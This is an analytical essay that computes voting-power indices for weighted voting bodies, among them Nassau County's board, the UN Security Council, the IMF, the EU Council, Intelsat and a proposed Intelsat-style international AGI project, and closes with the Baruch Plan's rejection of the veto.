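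The board's next plan, in 1972, was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2]. Hempstead's supervisors now had 70 of the 130 votes, one short of the threshold, and the drafters had chosen these numbers with a computer so that power would approximate population. A recount gives 54 swings, divided 15, 15, 11, 7, 3 and 3. That puts Hempstead at 55.6%, against 56.2% of the population. (The table in the court record has 54.6%, apparently a slip, since its column adds up to only 99.2%.)

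County Executive Ralph Caso objected that under the plan a majority was no longer a majority, merely to preserve one form of representation. A trial court agreed and ordered the board to abandon weighted voting. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 1973. It added the largest excess of power over population, 3.8 percentage points, to the largest shortfall, 3.5 points, and found the total of 7.3 points tolerable. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 1974 without hearing argument.

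The 1982 plan was [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. The table shows its effect, first if Hempstead's two supervisors vote independently, as the county's analysis assumed, and then if they always vote together.

| Municipality | Votes | Share of population | Banzhaf index, independent | Banzhaf index, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 30 + 28 | 55.9% | 53.8% | 70% |
| Oyster Bay | 22 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 10% |
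| North Hempstead | 15 | 16.5% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Long Beach | 7 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Glen Cove | 6 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

In the independent column, Glen Cove has one swing and Long Beach has three, although their votes differ by only one. If Hempstead's supervisors vote together, they have 58 votes and need 7 more. Long Beach can supply them but Glen Cove cannot, so Glen Cove becomes a dummy. Hempstead gains a veto because the other four have only 50 votes in total. The second column may well be more realistic, because the same town's voters elected both supervisors. Its figures are far from the match with population that the plan was meant to achieve.

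Opponents of this plan attacked the way the courts measured discrepancies. Long Beach's excess was only 3.2 percentage points, but it gave the city more than twice the power that its population justified. They argued that the 1972 plan's total deviation, measured by such ratios, was 232% rather than the 7.3 points that the Court of Appeals had found tolerable. The trial judge saw no requirement to use ratios, put the 1982 plan's deviation at 5 or 6 percentage points and upheld the plan. The federal appeals court held in 1984 that the Supreme Court's dismissal ten years earlier had settled the question.

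The Supreme Court never accepted the index. *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971) concerned the election of Indiana state legislators in a large district with many seats. Banzhaf's mathematics suggests that such districts favour their voters. If a district has nine times as many people and nine times as many seats, one voter's chance of deciding the election falls only to about a third, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. But the voter helps to choose nine times as many legislators, so their total influence is about three times as large. The Court answered that the calculation was theoretical and took no account of party, race or past voting.

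The question came up again in the US Supreme Court's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). Three citywide officials had two votes each on New York City's Board of Estimate, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one each. Brooklyn, with 2.2 million people, had the same single vote as Staten Island, with 350,000. A majority required 6 of the 11 votes, so the board's voting rule was [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

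The city used the Banzhaf index to defend this arrangement. The opinion reports 104 decisive combinations for each citywide official and 48 for each borough president, out of 552. An ordinary count of swings gives 52 and 24 out of 276, which are the same shares, 18.8% and 8.7%. The city then divided each official's share by the square root of the population that elected them and added the results for each voter's four representatives. By this calculation, a Staten Island voter had about 26% more power than the ideal and a Brooklyn voter about 5% less. The parties put the total deviation at 30.8%, but it was 78% under the population-based method that the Court preferred.

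The Court rejected the index because it ignored partisanship, race and voting habits, and because it did not describe how the board worked from day to day. The justices found the board's structure unconstitutional. Justice Harry Blackmun added that even 30.8% was too much.

The ruling concerned how to compare citizens' representation, and it does not discredit counting coalitions. The US Supreme Court used coalitions in its own reasoning when it rejected the city's claim that the three citywide officials, with 6 of 11 votes, were in control. Those officials could be sure of winning only if all three agreed. On the budget, where the mayor had no vote, the other two had 4 of 9 votes and always needed a borough president.

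Eight Nassau County voters relied on this decision to bring a new case, arguing that the Supreme Court had rejected Banzhaf's method. In 1993 the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled that the county's weighted voting violated the Equal Protection Clause. The county replaced the board with a legislature of 19 members, each elected from a separate district.

### The UN Security Council

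The Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. Except on procedural questions, a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it. A weighted vote gives the same rule if each permanent member has 7 votes, each elected member has 1, and a decision needs 39. Together, the five permanent members have 35 votes, so they need the support of four elected members. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes.

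A winning coalition therefore consists of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. The ten elected members can form 1,024 sets, of which 176 have three members or fewer, so 848 coalitions can pass a decision.

Each permanent member of the UN Security Council is essential to all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is essential only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which can happen in 84 ways. Counting each case in which a member is essential as a swing, the total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. The ten elected members together hold 840 of these swings, or 16.5%.

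On the Shapley-Shubik index, an elected member is the pivot when it joins ninth, after the five permanent members and three elected ones. Each of the 84 swings contributes 8! × 6! ÷ 15! = 1/45,045, so each elected member has 84/45,045, or 0.19%, of the power, and all ten together have 1.9%. A permanent member is about 10 times as powerful as an elected one on the Banzhaf index and about 105 times on the Shapley-Shubik index.

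The gap comes from coalition sizes. Elected members have swings only in coalitions of nine, which is in the middle of the range, where the Shapley-Shubik index gives a swing very little weight. Permanent members have them in coalitions of nine to fifteen. A swing in the coalition of all fifteen counts for 1/15, as much as 3,003 swings in coalitions of nine. About three quarters of a permanent member's Shapley-Shubik figure comes from the 56 coalitions that include at least eight elected members.

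The assumptions about voters lead to the same result. If every member tosses a coin, all five permanent members vote yes once in 32 times, and exactly three of the other nine elected members do so about 16% of the time. An elected member therefore has a swing in about one vote in 200. If proposals instead differ in their general appeal, the permanent members are likely to agree only on popular ones, which also attract most of the elected members. When each member has a 90% chance of voting yes, all five permanent members do so 59% of the time, but exactly three of the other nine elected members do so only about six times in 100,000. A proposal that all the permanent members support therefore almost never depends on one elected member's vote.

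The choice of index even affects the conclusion about whether a past reform helped the elected members. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members, and a decision required seven votes.

| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | All elected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, before 1965 | 18.1% | 1.59% | 9.5% |
| Banzhaf index, since | 16.7% | 1.65% | 16.5% |
| Shapley-Shubik index, before 1965 | 19.7% | 0.22% | 1.3% |
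| Shapley-Shubik index, since | 19.6% | 0.19% | 1.9% |

Enlargement made an individual elected seat slightly more powerful on the Banzhaf index and slightly less powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index. The elected members as a group gained power on both indices.

Any seven elected members can also block a decision, because only three remain to support the permanent five. Neither percentage conveys this power. The Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. If two permanent members abstain, a decision needs six elected members instead of four, so a model with only yes and no votes understates how much elected members matter.

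### The IMF

Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the fund's unit of account) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. The IMF lists the US quota in 2026 as 82,994.2 million SDRs, which gives it 829,942 votes out of roughly 5 million. With the basic votes, the US share is 16.49%.

The most important decisions, such as amendments and changes to quotas, need 85% of the votes. The other 190 members together have 83.51%, so they cannot pass these decisions without the United States. No other member has a veto. Japan has the next largest share, 6.14%, which leaves the rest with 93.86%, enough to pass a decision without it. Blocking a decision without the United States takes at least three members, for example Japan, China and Germany, which together have 17.53%.

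Some decisions need 70% of the votes, and blocking these takes more than 30%. The United States, Japan and China together have 28.71%, so the United States needs at least three partners to block a decision.

The 85% veto has a margin of only 1.5 percentage points. A proportional increase in all quotas, such as the one members agreed to in December 2023, does not change that margin, but a new quota formula could. According to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), the fund is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, and a group of developing countries wants protection for small members.

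For ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority, Petróczy calculates a US Banzhaf index of 23.26%, well above the country's share of the votes. The other large members, such as Japan at 5.54%, all have indices slightly below their vote shares. The United States benefits because one large member among many small ones usually has extra power when everyone votes at random.

At 85%, the US index falls to 2.90%, the same as the indices of Japan, China and Germany, even though only the US has a veto. France and the United Kingdom have 2.89%.

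The reason is that the members left out of a winning coalition can together hold at most 15% of the votes. Leaving out Japan uses 6.14 of those 15 percentage points, which could instead be used to leave out dozens of small countries in an enormous number of combinations. Nearly all winning coalitions therefore include Japan, and nearly all of them are so close to the threshold that they would fail without it. Japan is essential to almost as many winning coalitions as the United States, which is essential to all of them.

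That count treats every winning coalition as equally likely, however odd its membership. In a more familiar situation, one large member opposes a proposal that all the others support. The United States can block such a proposal alone, but Japan cannot.

Under the Shapley-Shubik index, by contrast, raising the threshold from a simple majority to 85% barely reduces the US figure, from about 20% to about 18%. Both figures are approximations that treat the other 190 members as a crowd of small voters. The 18% is the chance that the United States arrives after they have contributed at least 68.51 of their 83.51 points, which makes it the pivot. Petróczy advises against this index for bodies with a few large members and many small ones, because it tends to underestimate the largest. At 85%, however, the Banzhaf index gives the United States a much lower figure.

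Other indices give different results even under simple majority. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues apply the Felsenthal index, which is based only on the winning coalitions with the fewest members. On the Board of Governors, where every country votes separately, a majority requires at least nine countries. The nine largest have just over half the votes, and no nine can reach a majority without the United States. The United States therefore belongs to every nine-member winning coalition, but the index divides each coalition's power equally among its members. This gives the United States 11%, less than half its Banzhaf index. The Felsenthal index gives no power to 111 of the 188 countries in the study, although they are not dummies, since each can still tip a larger coalition.

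A country can also gain power while its share of the votes falls. Petróczy cites a study by Dreyer and Schotter (1980) of a proposed amendment to the IMF's rules that would have given 38 countries a smaller share of the votes but a higher Banzhaf index. A government that bargains only over its share might oppose a change that increases its power, or accept one that reduces it. The threshold matters at least as much, and Petróczy finds that setting it at 58% or 59% would bring countries' power closest to their shares of the votes.

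### The EU Council since the Lisbon Treaty

The Council of the European Union, successor to the 1958 Council, no longer gives each state a negotiated number of votes. Since November 2014, under the Lisbon Treaty, a proposal has needed the support of 55% of member states (now 15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. As in 1958, the rule is stricter for proposals that do not come from the Commission, which need 72% of the states instead of 55%. Decisions on tax and security still require unanimity, so any state can veto them.

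Each half of the double majority protects a different group. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have 66% of the population and could meet the population condition alone, but they need ten more states to pass a proposal. The other 22 states easily meet the condition on the number of states, but they have only 34% of the population.

A blocking minority must also contain at least four states. Without this rule, three states with more than 35% of the population could stop a proposal. Germany and France together have 33.75%, so they could do this with any of 14 partners, including Denmark, which has 1.31%. Under the rule, they also need a fourth state, however small. Any 24 states can therefore pass a proposal, even if Germany, France and Italy all refuse and the supporters represent only 53% of the population.

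This could matter a lot in a particular dispute, but it hardly affects the indices. Petróczy and Csató count 21 coalitions whose result the rule changes, out of 134 million possible ones. Their population table confirms the count. Germany and France have enough population to block with any of 14 partners, Germany and Italy with any of four others, Germany with Spain and Poland, and France and Italy with either Spain or Poland. Germany, France and Finland fall just short, with 34.99% of the population. The count rises to 22 with the following year's populations.

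| State | Share of population | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.83% |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Croatia | 0.86% | 1.37% |
| Luxembourg | 0.14% | 0.85% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% |

Petróczy and Csató chose the Shapley-Shubik index because they think the states' views tend to move together. Twenty states have more power than their population share, but only a quarter of the EU's people live in them. Malta's power is about seven times its population share, because it counts as a full state towards the fifteen needed for a qualified majority. Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes in 1958 but no power in votes on Commission proposals. It now has 0.14% of the population and 0.85% of the power.

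In the Council, 13.2% of all possible coalitions can pass a proposal. Under the 1958 rules, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions could, or 22%. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both conditions at 60%, which would require 17 states. Petróczy and Csató calculate that this would reduce the share to 8.4% and strongly favour small countries. The group had not examined the effect on voting power.

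Membership changes also alter the balance. Several studies found that Britain's departure mainly benefited the large states. Another departure would have the opposite effect because the number of states required is rounded up. With 26 members, 55% is 14.3 states, so a proposal would still need 15, the same number as with 27 members.

### What calculation can and cannot establish

Whether a member has a veto or is a dummy depends only on the rules, not on how likely any vote is. The 190 IMF members other than the United States together have less than 85% of the votes, whether they vote at random, alike or against one another. An analyst can therefore state such findings as facts about a charter. The findings can still be wrong if the analyst misdescribes the body, for example by overlooking a clause about the number of states or the fact that two supervisors always vote together.

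Percentages for the members in between depend on which coalitions the analyst considers likely. Petróczy's review describes work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who gave more weight to coalitions of IMF members with close economic and regional ties. They found that, at the 85% threshold, the Dutch-led group of countries had more power than the United States. The United States still had its veto, but the Dutch-led group found partners more easily in their model.

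Their model uses ties between countries to estimate who will work with whom. A count of swings leaves out those ties and covers only proposals that are ready for a vote, so it cannot show who wrote a proposal, who persuaded a hesitant government, or which ideas members dropped because they expected a veto. Omitting the dropped ideas matters especially for the IMF's Executive Board, which seldom votes.

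The yes-or-no model also fits some decisions badly. When the IMF's directors choose a managing director from a shortlist of three, the result depends on how they combine their rankings. In simulations by Mayer and Napel (2020), which Petróczy also reviews, the United States did best when the candidate with the most first-choice votes won outright. The other directors did better with a runoff or with comparisons between each pair of candidates, although each director had the same number of votes under every rule.

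## Intelsat and a proposed AGI project modelled on it

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project takes its voting system from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary treaty. The United States held about three fifths of the votes but needed partners for major decisions. The AGI plan keeps the American majority, but a count of the votes shows that the United States could easily end up able to make major decisions alone.

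### The rules of 1964

Intelsat's members paid for the satellites in proportion to their expected use, and each member's votes equalled its percentage of the costs. Negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Forethought notes that this raised the US share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The initial US share was almost certainly 61.0%, as listed in the treaty's annex (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966), rather than the 60.1% that Forethought reports. The annex's nineteen shares add up to exactly 100%. The treaty also let newcomers take up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, so the US could fall to 83% of its initial share. Starting from 61.0%, that is 50.6%, close to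 the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas starting from 60.1% would leave the US with 49.9%, short of a majority.

A committee made the decisions. Each member with at least 1.5% of the votes had its own seat, and smaller members could share one if their combined votes reached that figure. Nine members qualified alone: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia, Italy, Japan and Switzerland. The other ten, all European, together held 5.7% of the votes. Ireland, with 0.35%, could vote only by sharing a seat.

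The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, and the US could win any such vote alone. But the US could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes besides those of the largest member. Britain, the second largest, had 8.4, so it and the US could not form a quorum by themselves. A boycott could prevent a meeting only if members with more than 30.5 votes stayed away. The fifteen European members had exactly 30.5, so even a complete European boycott would have failed if Canada, Australia and Japan attended.

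Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including those on the type of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges for use, standards for ground stations and the terms for new members. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which put the initial threshold at 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so the US had a veto, but it needed about a third of their votes to pass any of these decisions.

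Under the treaty, a simple majority decided everything except fourteen listed matters, which included the committee's rules of procedure. Forethought's overview of voting structures instead describes the simple-majority rule as applying to procedural issues.

For four of the fourteen kinds of decision (the satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches), a margin of 8.5 votes was enough if the committee had not reached a decision within 60 days. This lower margin applied only to Intelsat's first phases, up to the basic global coverage planned for late 1967. The other ten kinds stayed under the 12.5 rule.

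### Europe as one voter or several

The European governments had negotiated the treaty as a bloc, and the US had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. How well this worked depended on which margin applied and on whether the Europeans also voted as a bloc.

Suppose first that Europe votes as one. With the 12.5 margin, the body is [73.5; 61, 30.5, 3.75, 2.75, 2], for the US, Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan. The US and Europe together have 91.5 votes and can pass anything. The US and the other three have 69.5, four short of the 73.5 needed. Every winning coalition therefore contains both the US and Europe, so each has a veto, and Canada, Australia and Japan are dummies.

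After 60 days the threshold falls to 69.5, which equals the combined total of the US, Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe loses its veto. The US can now win with Europe, whatever the other three do, which gives eight winning coalitions. It can also win without Europe if all three support it, which gives a ninth. The US is essential to all nine. Europe is essential to seven, because the coalition of all five would still win without it. Canada, Australia and Japan are each essential only to the coalition that excludes Europe.

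Forethought explains the shortcut as a way to prevent the Europeans from blocking something permanently. The arithmetic fits that explanation closely, since the three countries had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The shortcut therefore needed all three, and a proposal failed if Japan sided with Europe.

Now suppose the Europeans vote separately and the ten smallest share one representative. The US then faces nine other voters, who can vote in 512 ways. In 421 of these, they give a proposal at least 12.5 votes, so the US has 421 swings. Counted the same way, Canada has 33 swings, Australia 31 and Japan 19.

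| Banzhaf index | Votes | Europeans separate, 12.5 margin | Europe as one, 12.5 margin | Europe as one, 8.5 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 53.7% | 50% | 47.4% |
| Europe | 30.5 | 35.7% (six voters added together) | 50% | 36.8% |
| Canada | 3.75 | 4.2% | 0 | 5.3% |
| Australia | 2.75 | 4.0% | 0 | 5.3% |
| Japan | 2.0 | 2.4% | 0 | 5.3% |

A European bloc weakens the US, but the US figure hardly changes across the table because the index shows only relative power and the bloc also weakens the three small partners. On the unscaled Penrose-Banzhaf measure, the US has a swing 82% of the time when the Europeans vote separately and only 50% of the time when they vote as a bloc. The shortcut raises the 50% to 56%, although it lowers the US index.

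Canada, Australia and Japan could have gained much more by forming their own bloc. After 60 days, the US would have needed one of the two blocs as a partner, as in [51; 50, 49, 1], so the three countries' 8.5 votes would have carried as much influence as Europe's 30.5.

Europe's veto under the 12.5 rule was fragile. Blocking a decision without the US required more than 26.5 votes, and the European bloc would have fallen short if it had lost 4. That would have happened if Britain, France or Germany had not voted with the bloc, or if Italy and Switzerland had both not done so. According to Forethought, Britain had successfully pushed for European countries to be free not to vote as a bloc.

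New members weakened the veto further. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had 8.1 votes left, and the two groups could have supplied the 12.5 votes without European help. Pakistan and Yemen joined in June 1965, and Nigeria and Venezuela that December. The Philippines followed in November 1966, as recorded in the Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964). Such a coalition would have needed nearly every newcomer at first, so the European bloc probably kept some of its strength for a while.

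### From 61% to 40%

The interim treaty committed its members to negotiate a permanent one. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, so it could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone.

The new board could make a substantive decision with either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of its members. The first condition alone would have given a member with 40% of the votes a veto, because the others had only 60%, but the second condition removed that veto. To block a proposal, the US needed at least three other board members to oppose it too. The EU Council's rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states works in the same way.

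The US also had influence beyond its votes. Comsat, a private company established by Congress, represented the US in Intelsat and also managed the whole system. It recommended which satellites to build, prepared the budgets and selected most contractors. COMSAT History's interview *Abbott Washburn* describes early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States".

American negotiators tried to keep this position. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US government paper on the negotiations, proposed that Comsat remain manager, at least for the present. It also proposed an annual assembly of all members, which would have little importance. Under the final agreements, the assembly gave each country one vote, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. The Americans' effort to keep Comsat as manager suggests that they valued that role as well as their votes.

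Forethought reports that most decisions under the interim treaty were unanimous in practice. This has at least two possible explanations. The smaller members may have given way when they expected to lose. Or the US may have adjusted its proposals to win support it did not strictly need, because it had created Intelsat partly for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and imposing its will would have undermined that. A record of the proposals the US changed or dropped would help to distinguish between these explanations, which a count of unanimous votes cannot do.

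### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Under the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

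Members would have votes in proportion to their equity, or ownership share, in the project. The US would receive 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, and all nine would invest in proportion to their shares. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from training frontier models without permission and from aggression against members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to governments and companies. Companies would share in the profits but have no votes.

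Most decisions would need a simple majority. The US is a dictator on these decisions, and every other member is a dummy. MacAskill acknowledges that for most decisions "the US can decide what happens", and he relies on the rule for major decisions to constrain the US.

The draft treaty in his appendix lists the major decisions, including which company develops the AGI, what limits apply to the values the developers give it, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Each of these needs two thirds of the votes.

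The US share of the votes may be higher than its 52% share of the equity, so the US may not fall as far short as it appears to. Equity bought by companies carries no votes, and unsold equity presumably carries none either. The US share of the votes therefore depends on who else holds voting equity.

| Who votes | Points of equity that vote | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
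| The nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The same, and governments that have bought half of the 23 points | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| The same, and governments that have bought all 23 points | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The US can pass major decisions alone in the first two cases, though in the second it exceeds the two-thirds threshold by less than one percentage point. Its 52 points are exactly two thirds of 78, so it loses this power only if the voting points total more than 78. That happens if governments buy more than one of the 23 points on sale, or more than eleven if the reserved equity does not vote.

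The proposal doesn't make clear whether the reserved equity carries votes. Vote share is supposed to be proportional to equity, but the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, while non-members in good standing receive profits, access to models and promises about their sovereignty. Non-members would also have no seat on the project's board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. The proposal divides half of the reserved 10% equally among countries and half by population, so even a country with 18% of the eligible population would receive only about 0.9% of the total equity, and it would not have invested anything.

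In the last row of the table, where governments own all the shares for sale, the US does need partners. The other eight founders have 15 points, barely more than the 14.7 the US needs. If they held equal amounts, the US would need all eight, or it could turn to the governments that had bought shares.

But the US could prevent this. The draft's major decisions also include whether to exclude a would-be member and whether a country is in good standing. As long as the US can pass these alone, it can turn governments away and leave the shares to companies, which do not vote. Treaty amendments are also major decisions, so the draft, read literally, would let the US rewrite the voting rules in the project's early years without any other country's agreement.

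A different reading of "two thirds" would give nearly every founder a veto instead of letting one country decide everything. If a major decision needed two thirds of all the equity, including unsold and non-voting shares, it would require 66.7 points, and the nine founders would have 67 between them. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a decision until someone else acquired votes. The draft refers to "vote share", which makes this reading less natural, but a real treaty would have to specify which reading applies.

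Intelsat's rule avoided this problem by setting the threshold at the largest member's share of the votes plus 12.5 percentage points, so that member needed other members' votes however its share changed. Suppose only the AGI project's founders vote and the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, about 2.8% of the votes each. Under Intelsat's rule, the US would need five of them, because four would supply only 11.2%.

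### The founders' consent

In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, major decisions also require the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition, probably by mistake, since the appendix is meant to spell out the same proposal in more detail. The omission matters because, in the first two cases in the table, this condition is the only one in the voting rules that stops the US from making major decisions alone.

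With the condition in place and the US holding 67.5% of the votes, a major decision needs the US and any five of the other eight founders. The others cannot proceed without the US, because they hold only 32.5% of the votes. Countries in good standing are dummies, since the US can meet the two-thirds condition without them.

A winning coalition needs the US and at least five of the eight other founders. There are 56 ways to choose five of them, 28 ways to choose six, 8 ways to choose seven and 1 way to choose all eight. That makes 93 winning coalitions, and the US is essential to all of them. Each of the other founders is essential only when the US and exactly four of the remaining seven agree, which can happen in 35 ways. The total number of swings is therefore 93 + 8 × 35 = 373.

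| | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 44.4% | 6.9% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 36.3% | 13.7% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 37.6% |
| Power to initiate action | 22.2% | 8.4% |

The US has a Shapley-Shubik index of four ninths, because it is the pivot when it joins sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth among the nine founders. The other eight founders share the remaining five ninths.

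The US is between two and three times as powerful as each of its partners on the Banzhaf index, and more than six times as powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index. The higher figure may be more accurate for allied governments that tend to respond to a proposal in the same way. Coleman's measures are more informative here than either index. They show that the US could block every major decision, but that its support could pass fewer than a quarter of those that would otherwise fail.

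Any four of the other founders could block a major decision, because the US and the remaining four would be too few to pass it. The four smaller Five Eyes countries could do this together, and so could the four chip-supplying countries. The US would therefore always need support from at least one country in each group.

Bloc voting would change these figures, as it did in Intelsat. If the four smaller Five Eyes countries always voted together, they would have a veto, and the US would need their support and that of at least one chip-supplying country. Of the 15 possible winning coalitions, the US and the bloc would be essential to all 15, and each chip-supplying country to only one. The US and the bloc would each have a Banzhaf index of 44.1%, and each chip-supplying country's would fall from 9.4% to 2.9%. South Korea, for example, would keep the same formal rights, but its vote would be much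 less likely to decide the outcome.

MacAskill recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the US, so that they can bargain harder and act as a more meaningful check on it. The coalition would help them negotiate the treaty but do less for them afterwards. On ordinary decisions, the eight are dummies and would still be powerless if they voted together. On major decisions, four founders can already block, so waiting for all eight to agree would make blocking harder.

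A small country has as much weight as a large one when founders are counted, but it may have less on the board. If the eight divided their 15 points according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably hold well under 1% and have no seat. The proposal does not explain how a founder without a seat would give or refuse its consent.

Once governments had bought all 23 points, both conditions would constrain the US. If five other founders held equal shares, the US would have 61.4 points and would need another 5.3 from other founders, the countries in good standing or the buyers. These countries would have some real influence over major decisions.

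If the US ignored the voting rules, the founders' split model weights and kill switches would still provide some protection.

### Why the US would have a majority

MacAskill's main reason for the 52% is feasibility. The US already dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the US controls alone, either through its companies or through a partnership between them and the government. Other countries would have no votes in that case, so even a limited say over major decisions is a gain for them. He also expects American control of routine matters to make the project faster.

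Joining would let the US share the costs, attract researchers who might refuse to work for a purely American project, and secure its supply of chips. The chip-supplying countries could also threaten to withhold equipment or offer it to China if the US refused. MacAskill adds that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the partners would ask so little of the US. These small demands make agreement easier to reach, but they are also a reason to doubt how much the agreement would restrain the US.

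Intelsat's history offers mixed support for the claim that the US would insist on such a large share. The US had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone and still accepted rules that required partners. Forethought points out that the US depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, since TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. This should let the allies bargain for better terms. But AGI would also matter far more militarily, which might make the US less willing to share control on any terms.

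MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, partly because the median democratic leader is unlikely to want a dictatorship. This argument works only if the median member's view affects decisions, and it doesn't affect ordinary ones, because the US decides those whatever the other eight think. The requirement for six founders to agree would give the other members' views real weight, which is another reason its absence from the draft treaty is serious.

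The partners' influence would therefore depend largely on which decisions count as major. The draft's list covers deployment and the release of model weights, but not the annual budget or the start of a particular training run. A general policy for safe development does need two thirds of the votes. The draft also has no procedure for settling disputes about whether a decision is major. On Intelsat's permanent board, the chairman classified each question as procedural or substantive, and a two-thirds majority could overrule the chairman. If a simple majority settled such disputes in the AGI project, the US could decide alone which decisions required its partners' support.

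MacAskill describes the details of the proposal as "almost certainly off-base" and says he is not confident that an international project is the best feasible option. His main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that it could make slow or poor decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve itself will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to build AI that does what people intend.

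The objections to the project depend on the alternative. Compared with regulated private companies, it would put the technology in one place, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. Compared with a project led by the United Nations, it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or even a conflict. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone outside the US a meaningful say.

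The stakes could also be far higher than they were for satellites. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another Forethought note, suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough. The "ordinary" decisions, on which the US would hold a majority, would then include matters that no international organisation has ever controlled.

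Like Intelsat's first treaty, the AGI draft is an interim arrangement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted a weak position at first because all sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power in the second round. The partners in an AGI project could not count on the lead shrinking. If AGI widened it, they would be renegotiating with a much stronger US, after several years in which they might have had no effective votes. Forethought acknowledges in its study of Intelsat that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

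## Other proposed international and multi-stakeholder bodies

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could veto every major decision. By contrast, the American plan for atomic energy in 1946 would have barred every country, including the United States, from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It called for an Atomic Development Authority with full control over nuclear production, research and technical information, and with the right to inspect. According to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the authority's central body would decide by majority vote and would not answer to the Security Council.

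Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so each of them could block action against itself. Baruch told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," in a speech that Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, relayed to his government (*312 evatt to chifley and makin*). Treaty wording from the negotiations, in a document held by the National Library of New Zealand, also barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspections.

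The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision. If a penalty had still needed seven votes but no member had a veto, each permanent member's position would have changed as follows.

| | With the veto | Without the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 5.6% | 20.5% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 37.4% |
| Power to initiate action | 2.9% | 14.1% |

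On the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a permanent member would have become almost four times as powerful if all five had given up their vetoes, because it would no longer have needed the consent of the other four. The Soviet Union had little use for that kind of power because it wanted to be sure of stopping a penalty against itself. The 37.4% figure assumes that the other members vote at random, but Poland was the only other member in the Soviet camp, and blocking a penalty would have taken five votes. If seven of the remaining nine members had consistently followed the United States, the Soviet Union would have been a dummy, meaning that its vote could never have changed the outcome.

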